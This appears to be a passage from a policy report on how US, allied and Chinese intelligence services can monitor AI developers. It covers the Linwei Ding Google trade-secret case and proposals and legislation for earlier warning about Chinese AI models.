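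Section 609 would change definitions in the National Security Act and the scope of the director's duty to share intelligence. Under the current Act, "national intelligence" includes information gathered inside the United States if it bears on national security. A definition limited to foreign matters would give the director a weaker claim to see what other departments learn from American AI companies, even if the companies shared it voluntarily.

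## Rules in other democracies, and how China watches American developers

American intelligence agencies depend on what American AI companies publish or agree to share. British, Canadian and German agencies also face limits at home, though the limits differ by country. Their laws matter to Washington because the American rules on US persons don't bind foreign services.

### Britain

In British intelligence law, a person's location matters more than their nationality. Under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, MI6, the foreign intelligence service, gathers information on the "actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands", meaning the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. Its remit therefore excludes Google DeepMind's researchers in London but includes a British researcher who moves to California.

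The Act is looser for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ may work for national security, for the country's economic well-being or against serious crime, and only the economic purpose is restricted to people outside the British Islands. It therefore can't study a London laboratory for the sake of British prosperity, but it could if the laboratory's model affected national security.

MI5, the domestic security service, protects the country against threats such as espionage, terrorism and sabotage. It could investigate a Chinese agent inside DeepMind, but a company that is only building a better model is hardly that kind of threat.

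All three services need a warrant under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* to intercept messages. The grounds in *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications* follow the same pattern as GCHQ's remit. A warrant for national security can cover someone in Britain, while a warrant for economic well-being must also serve national security and can only seek information about people abroad. The minister must consider the interception proportionate, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve the warrant. GCHQ can also intercept in bulk, mainly to capture the communications of people overseas, but it normally needs a separate warrant to pick out the messages of someone in Britain.

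The 1994 Act requires the minister, before approving a break-in, to consider whether the service could reasonably get the same result by other means. This may be a laboratory's best protection, because Britain's AI Security Institute already tests companies' models by agreement, and a minister would struggle to argue that only a break-in could reveal what a model can do. The argument would be easier if a company refused all tests and officials had good reason to think its model could disable hospitals. Even then, American law wouldn't allow a national-security wiretap on a company with no foreign ties.

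### Canada and Germany

Canada has a firmer rule. The 2019 Communications Security Establishment Act forbids the agency of that name, Canada's counterpart to the NSA, from directing its foreign-intelligence activities at Canadians anywhere or at any person in Canada. The ban has no exception for national security. A company incorporated in Canada counts as Canadian, so Cohere, an AI developer in Toronto, is protected at home and abroad. An American engineer is also protected while visiting Cohere's Toronto office.

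The agency may still read Cohere's papers, because the Act allows it to use public information. It may also help the police or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, but only within their existing powers. The security service can investigate a foreign spy at Cohere, but its separate power to gather foreign intelligence inside Canada excludes Canadian citizens, permanent residents and companies. No Canadian service could therefore spy on Cohere just to learn how good its next model is.

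Germany's leading case is the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of 19 May 2020 on a complaint brought mainly by foreign journalists against the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service. The court held that the constitutional right to private telecommunications binds German authorities wherever they act and protects foreigners abroad as well as Germans. The prevailing American view is that the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad.

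The court allowed the BND to intercept foreign communications on a large scale, but required clearly defined purposes, protection for confidential relationships such as those between journalists and their sources, and independent oversight. When parliament rewrote the BND's statute in 2021, it excluded German citizens, German companies and anyone in Germany from this type of surveillance. To read a German laboratory's messages, an agency has to use a different law, which requires suspicion of certain serious crimes or a link to listed dangers such as terrorism, and developing a surprisingly good model is not one of those grounds.

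Engineers at OpenAI in San Francisco and at DeepSeek therefore have, at least on paper, a constitutional right against German surveillance. The BND may still intercept their messages for a permitted purpose. The 2021 law also forbids it to use this surveillance to give businesses a competitive advantage, a rule similar to the American ban on collecting trade secrets.

### Could an ally spy on American companies for Washington?

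The United States shares signals intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The group, known as the Five Eyes, grew out of a British-American agreement in 1946. Critics have long suspected the partners of spying on each other's citizens and swapping the results.

British law could allow half of such a swap. The 1994 Act has no exemption for allies' companies, and MI6's remit covers anyone outside the British Islands. Under section 7, a minister can authorise acts abroad that would otherwise break British law, including hacking a foreign computer from Britain. In principle, a minister could authorise an operation against a laboratory in San Francisco, though the operation would still be a crime in California.

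Washington is not allowed to ask for this, because Executive Order 12333 bars agencies from asking others to do what they may not do themselves. It is less clear what would happen if Britain spied on OpenAI unasked and offered the results. A report on OpenAI's next model isn't foreign intelligence, so the CIA would probably struggle to find a lawful reason to keep it. But it could keep a British report that Chinese hackers had stolen the model. If unrequested reports on American laboratories kept arriving, a court or a congressional committee might reasonably suspect that Washington had tacitly asked for them.

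Britain has a similar rule. Section 9 of the Investigatory Powers Act, as passed in 2016, forbids anyone in Britain from asking a foreign authority to intercept the messages of a person believed to be in the British Islands, unless a suitable British warrant already covers that person. The section applies only to requests for interception, so it doesn't cover information that an ally volunteers or gets from a human source.

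By convention, the five partners don't normally target each other's people. A draft NSA directive from 2005 described this understanding between the United States and Britain, but it included an exception that allowed the NSA to target British people without Britain's consent when American interests required it. Edward Snowden leaked the draft, and the Guardian published it in 2013.

Two episodes, neither involving AI, show how such limits can fail. In 2013 a Canadian judge, Richard Mosley, found that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had obtained warrants to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad without telling the court that it would ask Five Eyes partners to help, which it then did. In 2015 a German parliamentary inquiry learned that the BND had searched its intercepts for terms supplied by the NSA, some of which concerned European companies and officials.

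Nobody outside the agencies knows whether an ally has collected secrets from an American AI laboratory, or what the partners' current agreements allow. Routine collection seems unlikely. Britain relies heavily on American intelligence and would risk that access to learn things it can often find out by asking the companies.

### China's intelligence law and its readers of foreign science

In China, by contrast, Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to request that help. People who obstruct the agencies' work risk up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. If the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, asked DeepSeek how good its next model was, the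 company could not realistically refuse.

Article 7 creates a duty to help the intelligence agencies when they ask. People often quote it as evidence that the agencies have asked, which it is not. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights, but no independent court can make them do so. American law can compel companies to help with surveillance too, but mainly of foreigners and under a court's supervision. The difference matters most for a net assessment, which compares the two countries' AI, because Beijing can order Chinese companies to supply information about their own work, while Washington has to persuade American ones.

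Much of China's monitoring of American developers consists of reading published material. *China's STI Operations* (2021), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, describes the country's system for gathering science and technology intelligence (STI). Its central body, now called the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, dates from 1956 and belongs to the science ministry. It and a network of other institutes collect foreign papers, patents, conference proceedings and technical standards, then index, translate and analyse them for officials, researchers and companies. Hannas and Chang argue that American agencies use open sources mainly to support secret reporting, whereas their Chinese counterparts turn to open sources first. A 1991 Chinese handbook on collecting defence science estimated that open sources could meet 80 per cent or more of the need, a figure that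 experts in Washington also often cite.

The system probably matters less for AI than for older fields, because DeepSeek's engineers have little need for a state institute to tell them about a new paper from Google. It may be more useful to officials, who need someone to tell them which foreign work is important, a service Washington lacked in the case of DeepSeek.

China also recruits people. Its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered scientists abroad good pay and research money to work in China. A US Senate investigation reported in 2019 that the plan had attracted more than 7,000 scientists by 2017. Cities and provinces run their own programmes. Joining such a scheme is usually legal, although hiding it from an American employer or grant-giver may not be. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future,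 judged it almost certain that China would keep using both foreign recruitment and economic espionage.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer involves both a talent programme and a start-up. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later he began copying confidential files, and he continued until the spring of 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he pasted text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account.

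Ding took plans for the hardware and software that train large models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) lists details of Google's own AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in the early charges and 1,255 documents, with about 14,000 pages, at a later hearing.

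While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government. He wrote in his application that he planned to help China acquire internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

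A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors widened the case in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In January 2026 a trial jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

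On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). For economic espionage, prosecutors also have to prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

The main problem was that prosecutors had built the theft charges on what Ding copied between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with the Chinese state dated from September 2023 onward. They argued that he had planned to do so all along. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer his intentions in April from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors might have avoided the problem by treating the December download as a separate theft, but Chhabria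 didn't think they had put that case to the jury.

Even the later evidence was weaker than the charges suggested. Chhabria wrote in his ruling that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give its officials any secrets (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The judge thought that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

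On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing against his remaining theft convictions.

On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had bought a stake in Zhisuan, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions law applies to foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, so the department didn't have to show that the Chinese state was involved. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing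 to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

So far the court record in the case supports the claim that an employee stole secrets for his own company and hoped the Chinese state would become a sponsor or customer. It does not establish that Chinese intelligence has penetrated American AI laboratories, though people often cite the case as proof of that. The theft should still worry American companies, because if a government rewards people who bring home useful technology, some will steal it without a spy ever asking. Counterintelligence officers who look only for contacts with spies will miss them.

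### Newer evidence of Chinese interest in American laboratories

In 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the House Intelligence Committee to expect three kinds of attack on AI laboratories: hacking, disloyal insiders and distillation. Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* compares the laboratories with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated even though it was secret and isolated. AI researchers travel, publish, change jobs and work with many outside contractors, so a spy has far more ways in.

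The evidence for the three is uneven. For insiders, Feith cites only the January verdict in Ding's case. For distillation, he cites an April White House statement that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. The agencies' September advisory named six companies.

There is less public evidence of Chinese state hacking at the leading AI laboratories. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of the company's designs. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. But Chinese hackers have broken into Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies,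 and they would have an obvious motive to target an AI laboratory. A laboratory may also fail to notice a breach, or not disclose it.

The article also warns that Chinese hackers could know more about unreleased American models than American security officials do. This is possible because American law bars the country's own agencies from breaking into OpenAI, while Chinese agencies can try. The voluntary tests that began in 2026 reduce the risk only for models that companies submit.

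### What each side can see

Recorded Future found in 2025 that Chinese AI companies released their models openly more often than American ones did. That helps Washington monitor Chinese developers, but Beijing has other advantages in monitoring American ones.

| What an analyst wants to know | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| How good the rival's released models are | Can download and test many Chinese models | Can mostly only question the best American models through paid services |
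| How the rival built them | Often has detailed papers | Has fewer details in print, but researchers who talk, publish and change jobs |
| What the rival is building | Has satellite images and patchy records | Has satellite images, planning permits, press reports and company announcements |
| What the rival hasn't released | Needs intercepts or human sources | Needs hackers or human sources |
| What its own companies haven't released | Has to ask | Can order them to answer |

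Beijing can also read American court records. To convict Ding, prosecutors had to describe seven categories of Google's secrets in a public indictment and argue about them in open court, though they didn't publish the secrets.

Washington has the better view of finished models, and Beijing has the better view of the companies and people who make them. Beijing's comparisons aren't necessarily good, though. Its assessments are even more secret than Washington's, and a company ordered to answer officials' questions can still tell them what they want to hear.

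### Watching a rival and copying it

Most of the public evidence about China concerns copying American models rather than monitoring their progress. An official can judge whether OpenAI will soon have a much better model from test scores, a release date and perhaps the size of a data centre, while a company that wants to build such a model needs its parameters, its training methods or a huge number of its answers. Ding's files would have helped an engineer connect thousands of chips, but an analyst would have learned little from them about when Google's next model would appear.

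The number of exchanges can help tell the two apart. A few thousand questions are enough to measure a model's abilities fairly well. American agencies say Moonshot took millions of exchanges, far more than a test requires.

The American ban on collecting trade secrets for companies is meant to keep spying for the government separate from spying for business. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi each promised that their governments would not hack businesses to steal secrets that would help their companies compete. American officials have since accused China many times of breaking that promise. Chinese policy makes it harder to keep the two separate, because the state's science institutes serve companies as well as officials, and its talent programmes reward people for bringing back useful knowledge.

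Some Chinese monitoring of American laboratories may be in America's interest. Recorded Future compares today's fears about AI with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American leaders wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs corrected the mistake in 1961. President Johnson later said that before the satellites, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor." A Chinese leader who wrongly believed that an American laboratory was weeks from superintelligence could make a more dangerous mistake. Satellites can't show how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, so Beijing would want evidence from inside it.

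If a Chinese spy stole an unreleased model's parameters, Beijing would learn exactly how good the model was, and Chinese developers could start using it the same day.

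## Proposals for earlier warning, and what has been adopted

Since R1 came out, Washington has become much quicker at testing Chinese models after their release, but it has done far less, at least in public, to predict them. Most proposals for earlier warning address one of four problems: the government has too few people who can evaluate a model, no agency is required to compare American and Chinese AI, agencies make poor use of public material, and they learn too little from AI companies.

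### People who can judge a model

Three months after R1, Fist (2025) told a House subcommittee that Washington's first reaction had relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of its models. He wanted a permanent government team that would:

- predict what unreleased models can do from research papers, code and indirect clues
- interpret what foreign chipmakers disclose about their chips and factories
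- combine secret intelligence with information from the leading American developers
- forecast the effects on national security, particularly in cyberattacks and biology
- advise on technical policy, such as where to set the limits in export controls.

Fist argued that this requires people who have worked on frontier-scale models, almost none of whom work for the government. He added that the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45, while the median age was 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on the Apollo programme. He is right that experience with such models is scarce in government, but age is a poor measure of skill, and it is odd to compare a whole federal workforce with two crash projects.

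He suggested housing the team at NIST, the standards agency, because it can hire flexibly and pays fairly well. The government has since adopted about half of the idea. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the assessment of Chinese models to CAISI, part of NIST, which now tests them regularly. There is no public sign that CAISI forecasts unreleased models.

CAISI would be badly placed to forecast an unreleased model, because doing so may require intercepts or human sources and CAISI is outside the intelligence community. Closer ties to the spy agencies would help, but they might make American companies more guarded with CAISI's testers.

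*Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, criticized the government in June 2026 for carrying out the Action Plan too slowly. By then the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the testers finished, so slow testing was only part of the problem.

CNAS's *Red Lines* proposes that the Commerce Department publish an assessment within 72 hours of every major release by seven Chinese developers, including big upgrades of existing models. The department would send secret findings to other agencies, and to allies where appropriate, within 96 hours. CAISI would agree on a standard set of tests in advance with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. At a minimum, these would measure how easily an attacker can take over an AI agent built on the model, how easily users can get round its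 safeguards, and how far it repeats Chinese government positions. CNAS estimates the cost at $10 million to $20 million a year and says the commerce secretary could make the deadline binding with a directive.

No such directive is public, but CAISI has moved in that direction. Its study of R1 took more than eight months. It assessed GLM-5.2 within about six weeks of release, and Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. By August it had published five reports on Chinese models, according to CNAS (2026).

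The main objection to the deadline is that three days may be too short to measure a model's full ability. Testers can quickly show that its safeguards are weak, but finding the instructions and software tools that bring out its best performance takes longer. A low score in the first week could therefore falsely reassure officials. CNAS replies that even a preliminary test is better than leaving the developer's claims unanswered, which is reasonable if the testers present early scores as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. But even a perfect 72-hour assessment would come after the release, so it could shorten the confusion but would not give officials any warning.

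CNAS also wants the Department of Energy to run secret tests at its national laboratories. Testers could see how well a Chinese model can plan a military operation or design a biological weapon, tests that nobody can responsibly run in public. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would supply realistic scenarios. CNAS concedes that secrecy limits who can act on the results, and asks for summaries that the department could publish.

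### An office to compare the two countries

Producing a net assessment would take more than better testers. The think tank SCSP has proposed a national centre for techno-economic intelligence, where specialists in technology, company finance and supply chains would work together. In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced a bill for an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would have used secret intelligence and commercial data to compare American and foreign progress in technologies such as AI. Congress has not created either body.

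In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Director of National Intelligence to put more effort into foreign AI. By then, however, the director had a much smaller staff. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that she would cut the office by more than 40 per cent and save $700 million a year. She also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the intelligence community's long-range forecasts.

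Senators were pushing the same way. In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee's report *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) described a bill that would shrink the office and remove its power to set up national intelligence centres. The director could have convened temporary task forces instead, but would have had to hand any unfinished work to a single agency after 540 days. That would have ruled out the most obvious way to set up SCSP's centre. A year later some Republicans still wanted a much smaller office, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*.

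The cuts probably fell on the kind of staff that a net assessment needs, because the office mostly coordinates other agencies and a net assessment compares what several agencies and departments know. There is still a case for the cuts, since a CIA analyst can follow DeepSeek without the office.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that Washington calls AI a national security imperative while cutting the agencies and budgets responsible for it. The overall budget requests only partly support this. The administration requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and its report from the previous year. That is a small cut after inflation. The amount spent on monitoring foreign AI is secret.

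Others have proposed regular public reports. The Senate committee's 2025 bill would have created a China Economics and Intelligence Cell, run by the intelligence offices of the State and Treasury Departments, to publish a yearly report on China's economic and technological progress. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to report every six months on Chinese AI and its supply chains. A bill that Representative James Moylan introduced in November 2025 would require such a report every year.

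These reports would give Congress a baseline it now lacks for judging whether export controls work. They would cover only Chinese AI, though, and the office writing them would still rely on American companies to volunteer the information needed for a comparison. The office would also face political pressure, because companies that want subsidies would benefit from a finding that China was catching up, while those that want to sell it chips would benefit from a finding that it was far behind.

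### A home for public sources

Public material was the best evidence available before R1, which is why several reformers want an open-source intelligence agency with its own budget. The CIA currently leads open-source work for the intelligence community, and each agency also does some of its own. A separate agency could hire people who read Chinese and understand machine learning without waiting for security clearances, and they could work in ordinary offices with normal internet access. SCSP has argued for a dedicated body of this kind.

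The Senate committee said in its 2025 report that it had pressed the agencies for several years to use commercial data to follow China's money abroad, but that they had "struggled" to find and use such data. By then a public data set covered 20,985 Chinese development projects in 165 countries, worth $1.34 trillion. If agencies have trouble tracking roads and ports, which change slowly and are financed by published loans, they are unlikely to be good at tracking start-ups.

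Congress has so far considered more modest changes than a new agency. The House's version of the fiscal 2026 intelligence bill contained major reforms to open-source work, but negotiators left them out of the final act, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The House Intelligence Committee tried again with its fiscal 2027 bill, which would require the director to tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source work and how many people do it. The bill would also try to stop agencies from duplicating each other's work and order a study of how AI could help manage the collection of public material. The committee's summary also mentions better training for staff.

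Critics usually object that a separate agency would add another bureaucracy, cut off from the analysts who need its work. Another objection is privacy, because much of the "public" material that agencies buy, such as phone location records, is about Americans.

White House staff were already reading DeepSeek's papers in 2024, but they warned nobody. An open-source intelligence agency would have collected the same papers, and would have made a difference in January 2025 only if it also had the job of writing to senior officials when a paper mattered. The House's demand for budget figures won't create that duty, though it would show for the first time whether agencies take public sources seriously.

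### What AI companies know

American AI companies follow their Chinese rivals closely and can see when someone copies their models. S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, would give intelligence agencies more ways to talk to these American companies.

Section 701 would set up a three-year pilot in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center shares intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. Suppose the NSA learns that a Chinese company has bought thousands of false identities to open accounts with Anthropic. It could warn Anthropic, which could block the accounts and, if it chose, tell the NSA what the users had asked. If most of the questions were about finding software flaws, analysts would have a good clue to what the Chinese company's next model was meant to do.

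In its report on the bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee also directs the FBI and the government's counterintelligence centre to draw up a plan for two-way exchanges with AI companies and researchers. The committee suggests faster security clearances or one-off secret briefings for leading experts. It says it has repeatedly heard of a gap in the government's contact with them. Companies would provide information voluntarily.

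The rule against collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage makes earlier warning harder. The committee's plan complies with that rule because it lists only attacks, namely misuse of American models, break-ins, illicit copying and sabotage. It doesn't require agencies to explain a Chinese rival's methods. It also doesn't include collecting information from American companies about how good their own unreleased models are, so it would do little for a net assessment.

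A briefing can still be commercially valuable, and smaller companies may not get one. The committee would have to make sure that "frontier developer" doesn't come to mean only the few companies that already have staff with security clearances in Washington.

Section 704 would require the same NSA centre to offer outside researchers a test-bed of computers and software for studying the security of AI models, including unreleased ones. The test-bed would help the NSA build expertise, but it would add little to the government's knowledge of Chinese progress, because its purpose is to make AI more secure and companies can already submit unreleased models under Executive Order 14409.

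Of the proposals, Section 709 would tie intelligence most closely to a decision. The director would have to send the president and Congress's intelligence committees a report on the risks at least 90 days before the commerce secretary grants a licence to export AI technology. The committee's instructions cover advanced chips, chipmaking machines and the trained parameters of American models, as well as any agreement on AI with a foreign government. Each report would consider the buyer's dealings with China, the chance that the technology would be passed on, and how agencies could check that the buyer kept its promises.

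The committee argues that a single bad export decision could weaken American advantages for years and would be hard to reverse. It says it knows of no formal process that gives the president and Congress a full security assessment before such a decision. But the rule as described would apply to every licence, so an order of chips for a university in a friendly country would wait three months for a report from an office that has lost much of its staff. Analysts with hundreds of these reports to write would soon start copying old ones. A threshold based on the size of the order or the destination would fix most of these problems.

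Several smaller provisions deal with skills and espionage. Section 605 would send intelligence officers to work temporarily at technology companies. Section 606 would put a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department. Section 810 would treat any company based in China as an arm of a foreign state in economic espionage cases. If that had been the law, prosecutors would probably have found it easier to defend the espionage convictions that the judge in Linwei Ding's case threw out.

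The House bill overlaps with the Senate's. It would write the NSA centre's role into law and expand it, strengthen the sharing of information about AI threats, and significantly increase spending on frontier models for the agencies' own use. It would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, who would mainly help the agencies adopt AI rather than monitor foreign developers. Avril Haines appointed one when she was director of national intelligence, but Federal News Network couldn't establish whether anyone still held the post.

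### What Congress has passed

Of these yearly intelligence bills, only the one for fiscal 2026 has become law since R1. President Trump signed it in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The intelligence bill's most specific rule on Chinese AI gave the director 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek's app, and any successor, from the secure systems of the intelligence community and its contractors. The standards must make exceptions for national security and research, because analysts would otherwise have trouble testing the products they study.

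The act also gave the director 60 days to write a strategy for coordinating foreign intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, from collection to delivery, and for sharing it with departments that deal with exports, research and finance. This addresses a weakness, because much of what the government knows about foreign AI is spread among agencies that report to different bosses. The law requires the director to send the strategy to Congress, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it or report on whether it worked.

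Another section directs the NSA to publish advice on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. To write it, the NSA has to identify which parts of the development process would most help an adversary that obtained them. Knowing this would also help analysts of Chinese AI, since it shows what Chinese companies probably lack.

Congress ordered a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, on China's progress in biotechnology, but the intelligence part of the act doesn't order one on China's progress in AI.

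The table follows the main proposals through the Senate committee's two bills and the act that came between them.

| Proposal | Senate bill, July 2025 | Intelligence part of the 2025 act | Senate bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy for intelligence on emerging technologies | Section 612 | Yes, section 6623 | No new version |
| Removal of DeepSeek from intelligence systems | No | Yes, section 6604 | Section 612 would extend it to other listed Chinese companies |
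| NSA test-bed for AI security | Section 607 | No, but the NSA may lend outsiders computing power | Section 704 |
| Yearly public report on China's economy and technology | Section 516 | No | No |
| Sharing pilot with frontier developers | No | No | Section 701 |
| Intelligence report before AI exports | No | No | Section 709 |

The wider ban in the 2026 bill would cover Z.ai, which is on a US trade blacklist. The bill would also create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but it contains nothing comparable for AI.

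The Senate committee approved S. 4615 by 14 to 3 in May 2026, and the House committee approved its own bill that summer. Both were likely to depend on the annual defence bill for passage. By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither intelligence bill had become law by early December. Even if Congress passes one before the new year, the fate of the 2025 proposals suggests that negotiators may drop several of these sections.

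### Has warning improved?

The best evidence that warning has improved would be an official forecast that named a capability and a date, and a model that later matched it. Nothing published in 2026 meets that standard, though some of it comes closer than anything from 2024.

The annual threat assessment in March called China America's most capable competitor in AI. That had been true for years, and nobody could have used it to prepare for a particular model.

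In June, the Five Eyes partners went further, warning in a rare joint statement that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real attack, not just on paper.

Events soon supported them, when GLM-5.3 matched cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview had shown about five months earlier, in April. But the forecast wasn't difficult. An analyst could have taken the date of the American model and added the usual gap:

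April 2026 + 4 to 8 months = August to December 2026

"Months" is also an imprecise forecast, since it would have been right after three months or eleven. The statement was about frontier AI in general, so it doesn't show that the agencies had foreseen GLM-5.3 or any other Chinese model. That same June, CNAS used public sources to make a more precise prediction, that a Chinese system judged incapable of autonomous cyber exploitation early in the year could cross that threshold by the end of it.

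The best evidence that warning hasn't improved also comes from Axios's article. Axios reported that China and Japan had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. If that is right, the agencies had underestimated Chinese developers again, 17 months after R1.

There is reason to be cautious about that sentence, because Axios didn't name the officials it said it had spoken to or report what the agencies had expected. Expecting a gap of nine months and finding six would be a small error, but expecting three years would be a serious one. The Japanese example is also weak, because Sakana AI's product switches between other companies' publicly available models, which is little evidence of whether Japan can build one as good. Officials who want a bigger budget or tighter export controls also have a reason to say the threat is growing faster than they thought.

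The same article quotes President Trump: "we're beating China by a lot". He and the agencies may have been describing the same gap, since a six-month lead that seems long to a politician can seem short to someone defending a power station. His remark could also mean that warnings were not changing top officials' minds, which may also have been the case before R1.

Officials' handling of that summer's Chinese models gives firmer evidence. The White House was only starting to look into R1 a week after its release, whereas government testers had measured K3's cyber skills before anyone could download it. Together with the September advisory on distillation, this suggests that US officials now follow Chinese models more closely and understand them faster. The evidence doesn't show that anyone had predicted K3's abilities or release date.

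Outsiders may never be able to judge the agencies' predictions, because a forecast in the President's Daily Brief would stay secret whether it proved correct or embarrassing. The public sees a mixture of statements written to persuade companies, leaks from people with a grievance, and testimony from people who want money. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that China may well have "things privately that are really, really good". That is possible, but it is a guess, and outsiders cannot check how successful the agencies have been at finding out.

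### The risk of false alarms

Intelligence agencies often overcorrect after missing something. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had been much further along than American intelligence agencies had believed. In 2002 the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, and that judgement helped make the case for war. The presidential commission that investigated the failure found that analysts' earlier underestimate had made them readier to assume the worst.

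Chinese AI offers many chances to make this mistake because there are many releases and few of them matter. Suppose the seven developers on CNAS's list each release four major models a year, 28 in all, and two of these warrant a warning to the president. A very good team warns about both and correctly dismisses 21 of the other 26, but wrongly warns about the remaining five. The president then receives seven warnings, five of them false alarms, and may ignore the next one. These numbers are invented, but with any rare event, even skilled analysts will raise more false alarms than true ones unless they are very strict about when to warn.

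False alarms could also make monitoring harder. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, and the company responded by shutting off access for everyone. Axios suggested that American developers might now hesitate to reveal their most capable models for fear of similar controls. If officials react to every scare about a Chinese model by restricting American ones, companies will have less reason to tell the government what they have built, and net assessments will be less accurate about American capabilities.

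CNAS proposes measuring Chinese models against fixed thresholds, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack alone, instead of asking how far behind America they are. It argues that a ranking makes officials complacent when America's lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Thresholds would prevent some false alarms, because a Chinese model that overtakes an American one on a mathematics test wouldn't count as an emergency. But they can't replace the comparison altogether, because a president deciding whether American companies have time for longer safety tests needs to know how close the Chinese are.

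Agencies could also keep score. Analysts would write down the probability of a specific event, for example a 70 per cent chance that a downloadable Chinese model will match a named American one on a named test by 1 June. Once the date has passed, a simple formula known as the Brier score measures the error:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, so a team that averages worse than that over many forecasts adds nothing. An analyst who warned about everything would do badly, but one who never warned could score well because important models are rare. In the example above, giving each of the 28 models a zero chance of being important would score about 0.07 on average, so a team forecasting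 rare events has to beat that figure rather than 0.25 to show any skill. The scores could stay secret, but Congress's intelligence committees could ask to see them.
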